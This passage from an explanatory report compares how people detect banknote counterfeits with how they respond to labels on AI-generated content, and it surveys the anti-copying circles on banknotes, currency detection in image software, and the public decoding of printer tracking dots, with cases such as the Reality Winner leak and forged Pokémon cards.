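The 2020 experiments by van der Horst and colleagues tested how well people can tell fake banknotes from real ones by a quick look or touch. In the first, 63 members of the public and 14 central bank experts saw pictures of 60 notes on a screen, 20 of them fake, for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In the second, 30 members of the public and 10 experts handled the actual notes. Half of the public group wore sleep masks, so they could only feel the notes.

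The researchers combined hits and false alarms into d′ scores. To make these easier to read, the last two columns below convert each score into a hit rate and a false alarm rate, assuming that people missed fakes as often as they rejected genuine notes. Participants were generally more inclined to call a note genuine, so both actual rates were probably lower.

| What the public could use | Time | d′ | Equivalent hit rate | Equivalent false alarm rate |
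|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch only | about 1 second | 0.58 | 61% | 39% |
| Picture on a screen | 0.5 seconds | 0.86 | 67% | 33% |
| Sight and touch | about 1 second | about 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| Sight and touch | up to 10 seconds | about 2.4 | 88% | 12% |

A longer look at the screen did not reliably improve the public's scores, but more time helped when people could touch the notes. With only half a second, most participants thought they were guessing, but they did clearly better than chance. Experts did much better than the public throughout. The poor scores for touch alone count against the common belief that people can always feel a fake, although the one-second test left little time to rub the paper. The screen test also made it harder to judge notes by sight, because a still picture cannot show a hologram changing as the note tilts, and the watermark was barely visible.

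*Counterfeit or genuine* (Jonker, Scholten and colleagues, 2006) tested consumers and cash handlers in the Netherlands, giving some of them practice with an educational CD-ROM. Members of the public found 88% of the fakes without training and 96% with it, so training cut their misses by two-thirds. Cash handlers found 98% without training. The public wrongly rejected 14% of genuine notes overall, a higher rate than in the 2016 experiment. A third of the notes were fake, which probably made people readier to reject notes.

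Part of the 88% also came from practice during the test. Participants learned their scores after each of three rounds, and untrained people found only 83% of fakes in the first round. The 2016 participants improved during their test too. People get almost none of this practice in everyday life, because somebody who receives one or two notes a day may go years without handling a fake.

Telling people to expect fakes is less useful. In the 2021 experiment, 422 members of a Dutch online panel saw each note for one second and decided whether it was genuine. Half the notes had one counterfeit feature, but participants were told the share was a third, a half or two-thirds. When people expected more fakes, they caught more but also tended to reject more genuine notes, and their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, did not reliably change. A pink frame around the counterfeit feature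 improved detection a little compared with a frame around a genuine feature, so design can help people look in the right place.

Performance was poor, with a d′ of 0.39 on notes without a frame, equivalent to a hit rate of 58% and a false alarm rate of 42%. People who had handled cash at work did no better. In a repeat with 66 psychology students who could look for as long as they liked, d′ rose to 1.73. The experiments suggest that people can spot typical fakes when they are holding the note and trying, but are much worse at catching a single bad feature at a glance.

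### What AI labels do to belief

Reading an AI label requires less of people's eyesight than checking a hologram, because the label gives the answer in words. Readers still have to notice it and decide what it means for the post. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, reviews earlier research that found the wording matters. People correctly took "AI generated" to describe how something was made, but took "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean somebody intended to mislead them. In a comparison of ten label designs, every design led people to think the content was AI-generated or edited, but some inspired more trust than others.

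Readers can also take a label to mean more than it does. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. They did not take the label to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute the skepticism to participants assuming that the AI had done all the work, when it might only have helped a journalist.

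*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same drop in perceived accuracy in a nationally representative sample of UK adults, but only limited other effects. The drop was similar for one-sided and balanced texts.

Labeling images raises a further problem, because an AI-generated image can illustrate a true story. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested labels on political news posts in two experiments with 11,044 people. As intended, the labels made people less likely to think that AI-generated images were authentic. But they also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when their claims were true.

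This resembles what happened with clean banknotes. Labels make readers more suspicious without necessarily making them better at telling true posts from false ones. That is not very surprising, since a label about how a picture was made doesn't directly indicate whether the claim beside it is true.

Some findings conflict. The review in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* includes a study in which labels had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels lowered the credibility of correct science posts and *raised* the credibility of false ones. If that held generally, labels would be harmful. But the larger experiments found that labels lowered belief in falsehoods too, so for now it is better to treat this result as specific to science posts.

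Readers may also accept an argument even when they doubt its source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. AI labels therefore look like a weak defence against persuasion, even if they make people more cautious about headlines.

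One possible response is to label the risk instead of the method. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compare process-based labels, which explain how content was made, with harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. According to the summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both types reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label saying only that AI was involved had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Harm-based labels, or labels combining the two, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

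This limits what a watermark can do, however well it survives. A detector can detect that an AI system made a picture, which is enough for a process-based label. But somebody still has to judge whether the post is misleading before a platform can add the more effective kind of label.

Content Credentials can show more than the short labels tested in the experiments above, so those experiments leave open whether people would open a fuller record or understand it. Extra context can make a difference. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which people responded more favourably to generated news images when told that the images protected someone's privacy than when told that they saved money or when given only a plain disclaimer. The images still reduced trust in the news organisation compared with photographs. A signed record usually covers who made a file, when and from what, but not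 why.

### Posts without a label

Platforms cannot label all AI-generated content, so readers may take the absence of a label as a sign that a picture is real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that when only some posts had labels, people rated the unlabelled content as more authentic.

*Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment with a similar problem, in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images but made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. These participants were relying on the label to judge the claim, and a false claim beside a real photograph has no AI label.

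Readers can be justified in trusting unlabelled pictures more, depending on how many AI-generated pictures get labels. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures are AI-generated. If a platform labels 40 of those 50, only 10 of the 60 unlabelled pictures (17%) are AI-generated, so a reader would be right to trust the unlabelled ones more. If the platform labels only 5, then 45 of the 95 unlabelled pictures (47%) are AI-generated, which is close to the original 50%.

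Readers usually don't know which of these situations they are in. Even when most AI pictures are labeled, a missing label is less reassuring if the unlabeled ones come mostly from people trying to deceive. A tool that finds no mark should therefore report that it found none, and should not call the picture authentic.

### At a till and in a feed

Whoever is left with a fake banknote bears the loss, yet most of the Dutch public say they don't check their banknotes. A reader who believes a fake post usually loses nothing and may never find out, so people probably don't check the origin of posts more carefully than they check their cash. Some readers do have something to lose, such as a buyer looking at photographs of a flat. Unlike cashiers, who may offend a customer by checking a banknote, readers can check a picture without offending the person who posted it.

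The laboratory removes most of these differences. Participants in the banknote tests knew that there were fakes to find, while people in ordinary transactions get no such warning. Fakes made up between 10% and 50% of the notes in the European tests described here, compared with about 0.003% in circulation. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Van der Horst and colleagues cite visual search research in which people missed targets more than four times as often when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. Laboratory participants also don't have to argue with a customer over a false alarm. The detection rates are therefore best read as what people can do when they try, and they probably do a good deal worse at a till.

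Experiments on AI labels have a similar weakness. Asking someone to rate a post makes them read it, while a person scrolling through a feed may miss the label. Saying you would share a post is also different from sharing it. The labels' effects on belief and sharing could therefore be smaller in practice. These effects could also change over time as people learn what the labels mean or learn to ignore them, and a single session cannot show which. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), a Canadian evaluation of labels on social media posts, concluded that platforms' current approach was not working.

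### Checks by machine

Machines can do the checking that people skip. About four in five Dutch retailers who say they check banknotes already use a device, according to figures cited in the 2016 banknote study. In the experiment by Jonker and colleagues, aids such as ultraviolet lamps and infrared cameras helped people recognise genuine notes. This is useful for shops, where the risk of refusing a genuine note arises much more often than the risk of accepting a fake.

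Software could likewise look for a watermark in every picture on a platform, without relying on people to check. It would still need a low false positive rate, especially if few pictures are marked. If it wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in 1,000, then among a million pictures, 100,000 of them watermarked, it would wrongly flag about 900, which is few compared with the marked pictures it could find. A banknote machine with the same false positive rate would reject about 1,000 genuine notes per million to catch at most 14 fakes.

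The result of a check also has to lead to action. A bank's sorting machine can take a fake out of circulation even if the last person to hold it noticed nothing. A platform could also act automatically on a watermark, for example by keeping an AI-generated picture out of a photography competition. If the platform only adds a label, the outcome again depends on whether readers notice it and how they interpret it.

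## What independent examination of copiers and printers revealed

Sorting machines catch a fake banknote only after someone has made it. Central banks also persuaded manufacturers to build protection into copying equipment. Many colour copiers and some image software will not reproduce a banknote, and many colour laser printers add tracking dots to every page. The public did not hear about either measure when it was introduced, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who examined the products themselves.

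### Five circles on a banknote

Banknote printers once relied on fine line patterns that turn into visible ripples in a low-resolution copy. Murdoch (2006) explains in *Software detection of banknote images* that this stopped working once copiers could reproduce the lines accurately. Copier makers then added a feature that recognises a banknote and stops the machine from printing it.

*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a single page from the University of Cambridge, showed that the copiers detected a fixed pattern of five circles, each 1 mm across. The circles are usually yellow but often green or orange, and they stand out in the blue part of a scanned image. A simple filter can find them there, and the copier then tests whether their positions fit the pattern. Kuhn named the pattern after the euro and the constellation Orion. Designers often work the circles into the artwork. On the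 US $20 note from 2004, they are the zeros of small yellow "20"s scattered across the background.

Unlike a hologram, the five circles get in the way of a counterfeiter who wants to copy the whole note, so the counterfeiter would want them gone. In that respect they are more like an AI watermark, so Dennett's analogy partly holds, although a cheat can still choose an AI model that doesn't add one.

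Forging the pattern of circles is easy and does little harm, because the pattern only stops people copying the item it is printed on. Settlement cheques mailed in the United States in December 2025 had several sets of these circles.

### Currency detection in image software

In January 2004, users of Photoshop CS, then the latest version of Adobe's image editor, found that it would not open pictures of some banknotes. One of them contacted an Associated Press reporter, according to an internal Bank of Canada memo, *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004). Adobe had already referred the reporter to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which few people outside the industry had heard of. The Canadian official who took the reporter's call discussed counterfeiting trends but declined to discuss the technology, the companies using it or the central banks involved.

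The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (2004) faxed its members the same day to warn them that articles were likely, and attached a communication plan with prepared answers. The fax and plan became public because EFF sent requests about printer dots to ten federal agencies, and the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008.

The Federal Reserve confirmed the main facts within weeks. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) quotes a spokeswoman as saying the group gave the code to the digital-imaging industry for free. She would not say how many companies used it, because of confidentiality agreements.

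In March, the Bank for International Settlements published a fuller statement, *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The governors of the G10 central banks had authorised the work in May 2000. The group had 27 members, and several leading hardware and software companies had voluntarily adopted its Counterfeit Deterrence System. According to the statement, the technology could not track anybody's use of a computer. In September, Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official, likewise told colleagues that the system "does only one thing", which is to make counterfeiting harder.

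Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) tested the common assumption that the software looked for the five circles. He automatically generated large numbers of images and recorded which ones the programs blocked. The circles were necessary and sufficient for blocking on the photocopier he tried, but they were neither in software. The software opened one part of a £10 note that contained every known set of circles, and it blocked another part even after he had blanked out the circles.

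Photoshop and a rival program, Paint Shop Pro, made the same decisions on borderline images, which suggested that they ran the same code. Murdoch also found a reference to Digimarc, a watermarking company, in the code, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the code for the central banks. Adobe and the maker of Paint Shop Pro told him that including the code was optional and that they had not seen the algorithm.

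Two of Murdoch's other findings bear on the design of watermarks. In a scan of an English £20 note, the smallest squares that the programs still blocked covered only about 1.5% to 2% of the picture. The signal must therefore repeat or spread across the note, at least in some areas. The programs classified obvious banknotes and non-banknotes quickly but took a few seconds longer on borderline images. He inferred that they run a series of tests and stop as soon as the answer is clear. That would fit the central banks' promise that ordinary users would notice no slowdown.

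He could not produce any false positives. Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions of the code because they blocked too many harmless images. Few of the pictures people open show banknotes, so even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections, as with checks on cash. The version Adobe accepted seems to err towards letting banknotes through.

Murdoch tested what the software recognised but didn't test what it recorded, so the assurance about tracking comes only from the central banks. The assurance is plausible, because a program can block an image without reporting it to anyone.

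### Whether blocking reduces casual copying

The central banks' 2004 statements give no figure for how much copying the system prevented, and there seems to have been no public measurement since. The privacy assurance makes measurement harder, because if the software compiles no information about users, nobody can count the people who tried to copy a banknote, saw the error message and gave up.

Counterfeiting statistics are a poor substitute for examining the machines. Home printing was still common among US counterfeiters in 2005, so blocking had not ended it by then. But that doesn't show how well blocking worked, because older printers and software were still in use and the dollar had only just begun to carry the five circles. The $20 and $50 notes gained them with the 2004 series, but the $100 note didn't have them until the 2009 series. A copier that detected notes by the circles would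 therefore not have blocked a $100 note in 2005. Canada's recovery from counterfeiting after 2004 is also inconclusive, because it has too many other possible causes.

There is still a reasonable case that blocking helps. An error message may be enough to deter the National Research Council's "opportunists", at least those acting on impulse, but Murdoch did not expect it to stop people with technical skill. Blocking most likely reduces attempts by the least committed counterfeiters, who each pass few notes, though nobody outside the central banks can say by how much.

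Business Recorder reports that in 2004 the European Central Bank sought EU rules requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the system. Without published evidence of the benefit, that was a lot to ask of the industry. The voluntary system has lasted anyway, and in 2022 the central bank group and Digimarc extended their agreement to the end of 2029.

### The secret arrangement behind tracking dots

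Tracking dots do not prevent copying, so users had no error message to complain about. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history drawn from government documents, traces them to the early 1990s, when European central banks feared that cheap colour copying would lead to mass counterfeiting, and manufacturers, then almost all Japanese, feared heavy regulation. The manufacturers' trade association proposed a voluntary arrangement, which seems to have started in 1993.

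Under this system, each manufacturer put a code on every page and sent the association a list of its codes once a year. Police who found a suspected counterfeit scanned it with a program called BITMAP, which identified the manufacturer. They then asked the manufacturer which machine had produced it. By 1998 the association was sending the program on floppy disks to 23 countries.

Many organizations knew about the tracking dots, including police forces, central banks and competing companies. The dots still stayed secret for more than a decade, until *PC World* reported on them in late 2004.

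### How EFF read the code

That report led EFF to do its own examination. Its staff went to print shops, mostly branches of one chain in San Francisco, and printed eight specially designed test sheets. They began with a cheap computer microscope but later found, as a Xerox research fellow had suggested, that a magnifying glass and a blue light were enough, because yellow dots look black under blue light.

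Xerox machines printed the dots in a rectangle half an inch by one inch, repeated over the whole printed side. Each rectangle had 120 positions (8 × 15), each with or without a dot. Canon's dots were not arranged in such rectangles, and EFF had no method for analysing them.

The team guessed correctly that a dot meant 1 and a gap meant 0, and that each column was a binary number. It could not tell what the numbers meant, and worried that Xerox might have encrypted them. It needed patterns from machines whose serial numbers it knew, so EFF asked the public to print the same sheets and send them in with a page listing the printer's details.

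Volunteers sent several hundred sets of printouts from about 100 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, noticed that when the team printed the same page repeatedly on one machine, the right side of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps. This suggested that the right side held a serial number and the rest held a clock. The team had expected to find a serial number, but not the date and the time to the minute.

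Schoen put the cost at under $1,000. Once the printouts had arrived, five people took about a week to work out the code, which Xerox had not encrypted.

### How the dots store a number

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains that the positions in a column have the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and that a reader adds the values of the positions that have dots. Seven positions can represent any number from 0 to 127, but the serial number uses each column for just two decimal digits.

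An eighth position, the *parity* position, is above these seven. The printer adds a dot there if the column needs one to make its total odd. The leftmost column does the same for the rows. If a reader misses one dot, one column and one row will each have an even number of dots, and the missing dot is where they cross.

The first Xerox pattern that EFF published, before it could interpret any of them, shows how this works. It came from a DocuColor 12 in a San Francisco print shop. The guide places the serial number in columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, reading from right to left:

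| Column | Values with a dot | Parity dot | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 + 4 + 1 | no | 21 |
| 13 | 4 + 1 | yes | 05 |
| 12 | 16 + 8 + 4 | no | 28 |
| 11 | 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 | yes | 57 |

The machine's serial number was therefore 21052857. Columns 5 to 8 of the same pattern hold 12, 21, 6 and 5, which fits a page printed between noon and 1 p.m. on 21 June 2005.

Without the parity row and column, the grid has 14 × 7 = 98 positions for data. This is a small payload, comparable to the 72 usable bits in Collomosse and Parsons's example of an image watermark, but it is more than enough for a serial number and a time. EFF found that about four of the 14 columns typically went unused.

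Printers repeat the code across the page, which makes up for the fragility of individual dots. Each copy occupies a rectangle of half a square inch, so a US letter page (93.5 square inches) could hold at most 187 copies, though the gaps between them reduce the number. A torn scrap only a little larger than one rectangle may therefore contain the whole code.

Repetition also helps when print covers some of the dots. Suppose text and pictures hide one dot in five, at random places in each copy of the grid. A single copy would have too many gaps for the parity check to repair. But the chance of the same dot being hidden in five different copies is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so combining the copies would recover nearly all the dots. On real pages the gaps are less random, since a large dark picture hides neighbouring copies together, but most pages also have white margins where no print covers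 the dots.

### Other printers and other codes

EFF decoded only the DocuColor line, but it examined many other machines for visible dots. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* has about 200 entries, based on its own tests, volunteers' tests, press reports and manufacturers' statements. Roughly two-thirds had dots, about a quarter did not, and the rest were unclear. The results differ greatly between manufacturers, and even between product lines from the same manufacturer.

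| Product line | Dots | No dots seen | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Hewlett-Packard | 39 | 12 | 0 |
| Oki | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Samsung | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Xerox DocuColor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Xerox Phaser | 1 | 22 | 5 |

The list cannot show that a printer is untraceable. A "no" means only that EFF saw no yellow dots, and the printer may use a different code. In 2015 EFF added a warning that it was probably safest to assume that all modern colour laser printers include some form of tracking. It repeated the warning in 2017 and said that it also applied to the models listed as having no dots. EFF based the warning on government documents suggesting that all the major manufacturers had made a secret agreement. It could not confirm the agreement, and it offered to publish any manufacturer's denial. A "yes" may also be wrong, because a few of the patterns could come from the way a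 printer mixes colours or from poor calibration.

A second group, at TU Dresden, took the decoding much further. *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a study of 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so the sample does not represent the printers on sale in 2018.

The team found four types of pattern, including one that nobody had described before. According to Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*, the patterns' grids had 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. The 98-point pattern is probably the same code as EFF's Xerox grid, which has 98 data positions. Every type encoded the manufacturer and a serial number, and some also encoded the date and time. Schoen was therefore largely right when he guessed in 2005 that other manufacturers' dots held similar information.

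*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the announcement, explains that investigators value a deliberate code because its dots identify the individual machine. The unintended traces that every printer leaves in its output usually identify only the model. The Dresden group also showed that the code could be made unreadable.

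The dots were no longer secret when the Dresden researchers asked about them, but most manufacturers declined to comment. One referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, and TU Dresden reports that neither could provide any insights.

### What secrecy protected

| Measure | In use from | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Five circles | about 1996 | The pattern, in 2002 |
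| Detection in image software | 2003 | Its existence, in January 2004; the method is still secret |
| Tracking dots | about 1993 | Their existence, in 2004; the Xerox code, in 2005; four types of code by 2018 |

How long each measure stayed hidden seems to have depended mostly on whether users could notice it. Photoshop's currency detection displayed an error message, and the press reported on it within months of the program's release. Tracking dots were on millions of pages for over ten years, but they were nearly invisible and didn't affect how the printer worked.

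The code stayed secret almost entirely because people didn't know the dots existed. Once they knew where to look, a handful of staff and volunteers broke it in less than a year. According to EFF, Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code, but soon anyone could decode a pattern by entering it into a form on EFF's website.

The software detector's method has stayed secret for much longer. Its designers released it publicly as a sealed program, so Murdoch could test as many images as he liked and learn a good deal about its behaviour without learning how it worked. Tracking dots carried their message in plain binary, so anyone who could see the dots could see the entire message. An AI watermark with a secret key should be harder to read, although a public detector for it would allow the same unlimited testing.

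Outsiders who decoded one product line learned a lot about that line but only a little about others. EFF's result did not let anyone read Canon's code, but it applied to every DocuColor already sold and every page those machines had printed, including pages from years before anybody knew about the dots.

### A serial number without proof

The codes that EFF and the Dresden group published do not prove that a particular printer made a page. The parity dots only catch reading errors. Anyone who knows the layout can work out the correct parity for any serial number, so a pattern with valid parity could contain the serial number of a printer that didn't print the page. EFF warned in its project paper that malicious people who understood the system could misuse it.

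Proving that a code is genuine would require a secret key. The printer could use the key to calculate a short check value from the serial number and time, and police with access to the key could verify it. The four unused columns on the Xerox grid offer 28 bits, so a forger guessing at random would have about a 1 in 268 million chance of success. But every printer would have to contain a key, and a determined owner might extract it. The manufacturers may also have thought a check value unnecessary while they expected nobody outside law enforcement to read the code. Some codes remain undeciphered, and one of them could include such a check.

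Even a genuine code identifies a machine, not a person. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) describes how Dutch police looking for the buyer of a printer obtained sales information from the distributor on a batch of about 100 printers. The paper adds that investigators would need the printer itself to prove that it had produced a particular counterfeit.

In the meantime, Richter and colleagues propose using the dots together with the unintended traces that each type of printer leaves on the page. If the dots encode one model and the traces match another, investigators have a reason to distrust the dots. Agreement between the two doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger could have used a different machine of the same model.

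## What printer tracking dots were used for, and the objections to them

Tracking dots identify a machine, so investigators need other records to get from a page to a person. According to a 2004 news report on Dutch police work, reposted by Indymedia UK (2005), investigators use the printer's number to find out which country the manufacturer sent the machine to and which dealer received it. The dealer can then point them to the shop that sold it. EFF adds that sellers typically keep a database of buyers, so a search for the serial number can produce the buyer's name.

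| Step | What investigators need | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Page to machine | Readable dots and a way to decode them | Somebody forged the dots, or the code is unknown |
| Machine to dealer | The manufacturer's delivery records | The manufacturer is slow or refuses |
| Dealer to buyer | The shop's sales records | The buyer paid cash, or later sold the printer |
| Buyer to user | Print logs, witnesses or a confession | Several people share the printer |

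A case from before the dots existed suggests how much a serial number can help investigators. In 1971 activists raided a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent copies of its files to newspapers. According to Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier model and gave it a list of customers who leased one, but then stopped cooperating. More than 200 agents worked on the case, but the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid. A serial number on the copies would have reduced the list to one customer, although the activists could still have used somebody else's copier.

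The serial number on a page reveals little about anyone until somebody matches it to another record, such as a sales database, an office print log or a second page. That matching creates the privacy risk. If an anonymous leaflet and a signed letter have the same serial number, they probably came from the same printer. After EFF published the Xerox code, anyone with both pages could make that comparison without the manufacturer's help.

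### Forged train tickets and banknotes

The Dutch case became public in October 2004. According to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), by the European digital-rights group EDRi, police spokesman Ed Kraszewski confirmed to the website Webwereld that the national police used the codes. He said the method had "proven to be successful in the past", but would not describe any successes. Anonymous sources added that the railway police were investigating a gang that might be forging tickets on a large scale.

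Kraszewski's statement is good evidence that Dutch police used the dots. The anonymous sources suggest that the police used them to investigate something other than counterfeit money. This evidence doesn't show that the dots caught the gang, because the investigation was still open and nobody seems to have published the outcome.

The US Secret Service described its use of the dots only in general terms. Lorelei Pagano, one of its counterfeiting specialists, said in 2004 that it took information from them only when there was a criminal act. Central banks were more enthusiastic in private. In July 1995 the chairman of their study group on colour copying wrote to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, that a system for tracing individual copiers was already operating. According to the attached summary, which gave no figures, the system "considerably increases the likelihood" of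 catching counterfeiters.

No agency or manufacturer seems to have published a count of cases solved with the dots. EFF (2005) asked the Secret Service for records of specific investigations, including any unrelated to counterfeiting. The papers EFF later obtained from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing include meeting agendas, a distribution list for the tracing system and e-mails about press interest. The bureau's index, *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request*, lists no case records.

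The closest thing to a usage figure comes from Europol, the EU's police agency. In 2003 it persuaded EU governments to fund a central database of the codes, and by 2009 it was decoding dots for national police forces and training them. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that by 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. It gives no totals, so there could have been dozens of requests or thousands, and it doesn't specify what the documents were. Many were probably forgeries too, since Europol's counterfeiting specialists ran the service, but the system was clearly being used for more than its original purpose of tracing forged money.

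According to US figures, laser printers and copiers produced less than 4% of the value of the fake dollars passed in fiscal 2005, so the dots could not have helped investigators trace the rest. Past arrests may have helped keep the laser share low. But the dots could hardly have deterred counterfeiters before 2004, because most would not have known the dots existed.

### The arrest of Reality Winner

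On 5 June 2017 *The Intercept*, an online news outlet, published a top-secret report from the US National Security Agency (NSA) about Russian hacking around the 2016 election. About an hour later the US government announced that the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, a 25-year-old NSA contractor, for leaking it.

Readers soon noticed yellow dots in the published scan. Errata Security's *How Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017) showed that the dots encoded a printer's serial number and a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Its writer, Robert Graham, added that the NSA logs everything its printers print, so it could match the page to whoever had printed it. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code that turns your printer into* (2017) reported that others decoded the dots and got the same result, so the reading is solid. The claim that the dots led to Winner was an inference,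 which the Los Angeles Times (2017) presented as a possible explanation for how the government found her so quickly.

The FBI's own account is different. Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, an agent's sworn statement to the court, sets out these steps:

1. On 30 May the news outlet contacted the agency about a coming story and gave it a copy of the report.
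2. The agency noticed that the pages seemed to have been folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand.
3. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report, including Winner.
4. A check of those six people's desk computers found that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet.
5. On 3 June Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, taken it from her office and posted it to the outlet.

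Garrick does not mention the dots. He says Winner printed the report on or about 9 May, which matches the date encoded in the dots, but that date could also have come from the agency's print records.

The e-mail contact was a weaker clue than it sounds. emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret*, which also draws on the search warrant affidavit, reports that the e-mail was from March and concerned a podcast, but the leaked report did not exist until May. The postmark gave investigators another clue. According to Gizmodo, an *Intercept* reporter told a different contractor that the document had arrived in an envelope postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived, and that contractor reported the conversation to a government agency.

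Winner confessed two days before *The Intercept* published anything, so the image on its website cannot have exposed her, contrary to one popular version of the story. If the dots played any part, the agency must have read them on the copy it received on 30 May.

That remains possible, because Garrick states that the affidavit does not include everything he knew. The blogger emptywheel does not doubt that the NSA or FBI used the dots to confirm that they had the right person. EFF thought it quite possible that the dots played no role. Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017) concludes that investigators probably didn't need them, which seems the best reading. The agency would have needed its print records to make use of the dots, and it could look up in those same records who had printed that particular report. The dots could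 have mattered more if hundreds of people had printed it, because they would have identified the printer and the minute of printing.

### Pokémon cards with the wrong date

The best-documented success with tracking dots came from hobbyists. In 2024 auction houses began selling large numbers of what looked like test versions of Pokémon cards, supposedly made in 1995 and 1996 while the game was in development. CGC, a company that authenticates and grades collectibles, had certified them as genuine. cllct's *CGC investigating possibly forged Pokémon prototype cards* reports that one sold for $204,000 and that there were more than 700 public auctions of cards described as prototypes or playtest cards.

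A collector who posts as pfm then checked high-resolution images of the cards for yellow dots. As pfm reported in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*, many of the cards had dots in the same format as the Xerox code that EFF had deciphered. The dots encoded the year 2024, and many of the cards shared the same printer serial number.

The finding did not settle the matter for every card. Some cards, including black-and-white ones, had no dots. Others had a different code that pfm could not fully read, although a possible model number suggested a printer made in about 2016. PokéBeach's *Millions of Dollars of Prototype Pokemon Cards May Be Forgeries* reported that the first three "starter" cards had dates in 1996, while all the others identified by then had dates in 2024.

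The date in the dots comes from the printer's clock, which may be wrong. But anyone printing a card in 1996 is unlikely to have used a printer set 28 years ahead, so a 2024 date is strong evidence that the card is not from 1996. A 1996 date is much weaker evidence that a card is genuine, because it only shows what the clock read.

CGC asked owners at the end of January 2025 to return their cards for analysis, according to Kotaku (2025). cllct's *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation* reports the company's estimate that the cards made up less than 0.03% of those it had graded. One owner wrote on the collectors' forum that many people had received confirmation of a full refund. cllct estimated sales of the cards at more than $1 million, while pfm thought they probably exceeded $10 million.

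In this case the collectors needed only the date, which they could read from the dots because the code had been published. They did not need a sales record or help from a manufacturer or the police, and the dots did not give them anybody's name. If only the Secret Service had been able to read the dots, the buyers would have had to rely on CGC's certificate.

### How voluntary the arrangement was

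Peter Crean, who was a senior research fellow at Xerox, told Quartz in 2017 that Fuji, Xerox's partner in Japan, first added the dots to colour machines in the mid-1980s because of counterfeiting there. He said Xerox went along "because the machines came with it". Central banks and manufacturers began using their shared tracing system later, in about 1993.

No US law required the codes, but Crean said some countries would have refused to import the machines without a way to trace counterfeiters. He thought the United States might have tried to block them too.

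The 1995 letter to Greenspan fits his account. The summary says the Japanese manufacturers had developed the tracing system "voluntarily". It also says governments might eventually need laws to keep out copiers and scanners without adequate protection against counterfeiting. It does not make clear whether adequate protection would include tracing or only a feature that prevents the copying of banknotes. Either way, manufacturers that depended on exports had a strong reason to volunteer.

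According to an Associated Press report quoted in *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004), a US government request for bids from 1998 required any colour printer to include a tracing system. The system was meant to identify the machine if somebody got past the feature that recognises banknotes, or if that feature failed. The request set terms for companies that wanted the contract and was not a law for the whole industry.

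The marking was not completely secret. EFF's 2005 request quotes a German product sheet in which Xerox told buyers of one DocuColor model that the machine marked every copy, as numerous governments required. Crean said that Xerox told its salespeople not to bring up the feature but to confirm it if a customer asked. That policy helped only customers who already suspected something.

In 2015 EFF said it could not confirm a secret agreement among all the major manufacturers. In its 2017 statement on the Winner case, it dropped that caveat and described the tracking as the result of secret agreements between governments and the industry. The 1995 letter and the minutes are evidence of close coordination, including pressure on companies that were slow to answer police requests, but they are weaker evidence that every major manufacturer agreed to the same terms.

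### Objections and assurances

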